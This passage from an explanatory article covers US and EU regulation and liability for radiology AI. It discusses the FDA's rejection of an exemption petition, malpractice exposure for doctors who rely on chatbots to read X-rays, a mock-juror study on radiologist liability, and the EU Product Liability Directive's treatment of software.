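According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, the FDA rejected the petition on April 1, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. It also rejected the idea that a company with one cleared product can be trusted to develop the next one without review. Monitoring therefore supplements testing before sale but does not replace it.

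### Who is liable for a wrong reading?

Device law mainly restricts what companies can sell, so a US doctor who uploads an X-ray to a chatbot doesn't normally break it, although privacy law and the hospital's rules may forbid the upload. If the patient is harmed, a malpractice case usually depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Relying on a product whose developer warns against diagnostic use would be hard to defend.

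Courts have not yet settled how to divide responsibility between the doctor, the hospital and the developer, and this uncertainty can affect how radiologists work. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it than if AI had also missed it. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to follow up the software's false alarms as well as its correct ones.

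Manufacturers' liability is becoming clearer in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can also consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, so a disclaimer may not fully protect a chatbot's developer. Claims against doctors will still depend on each country's law.
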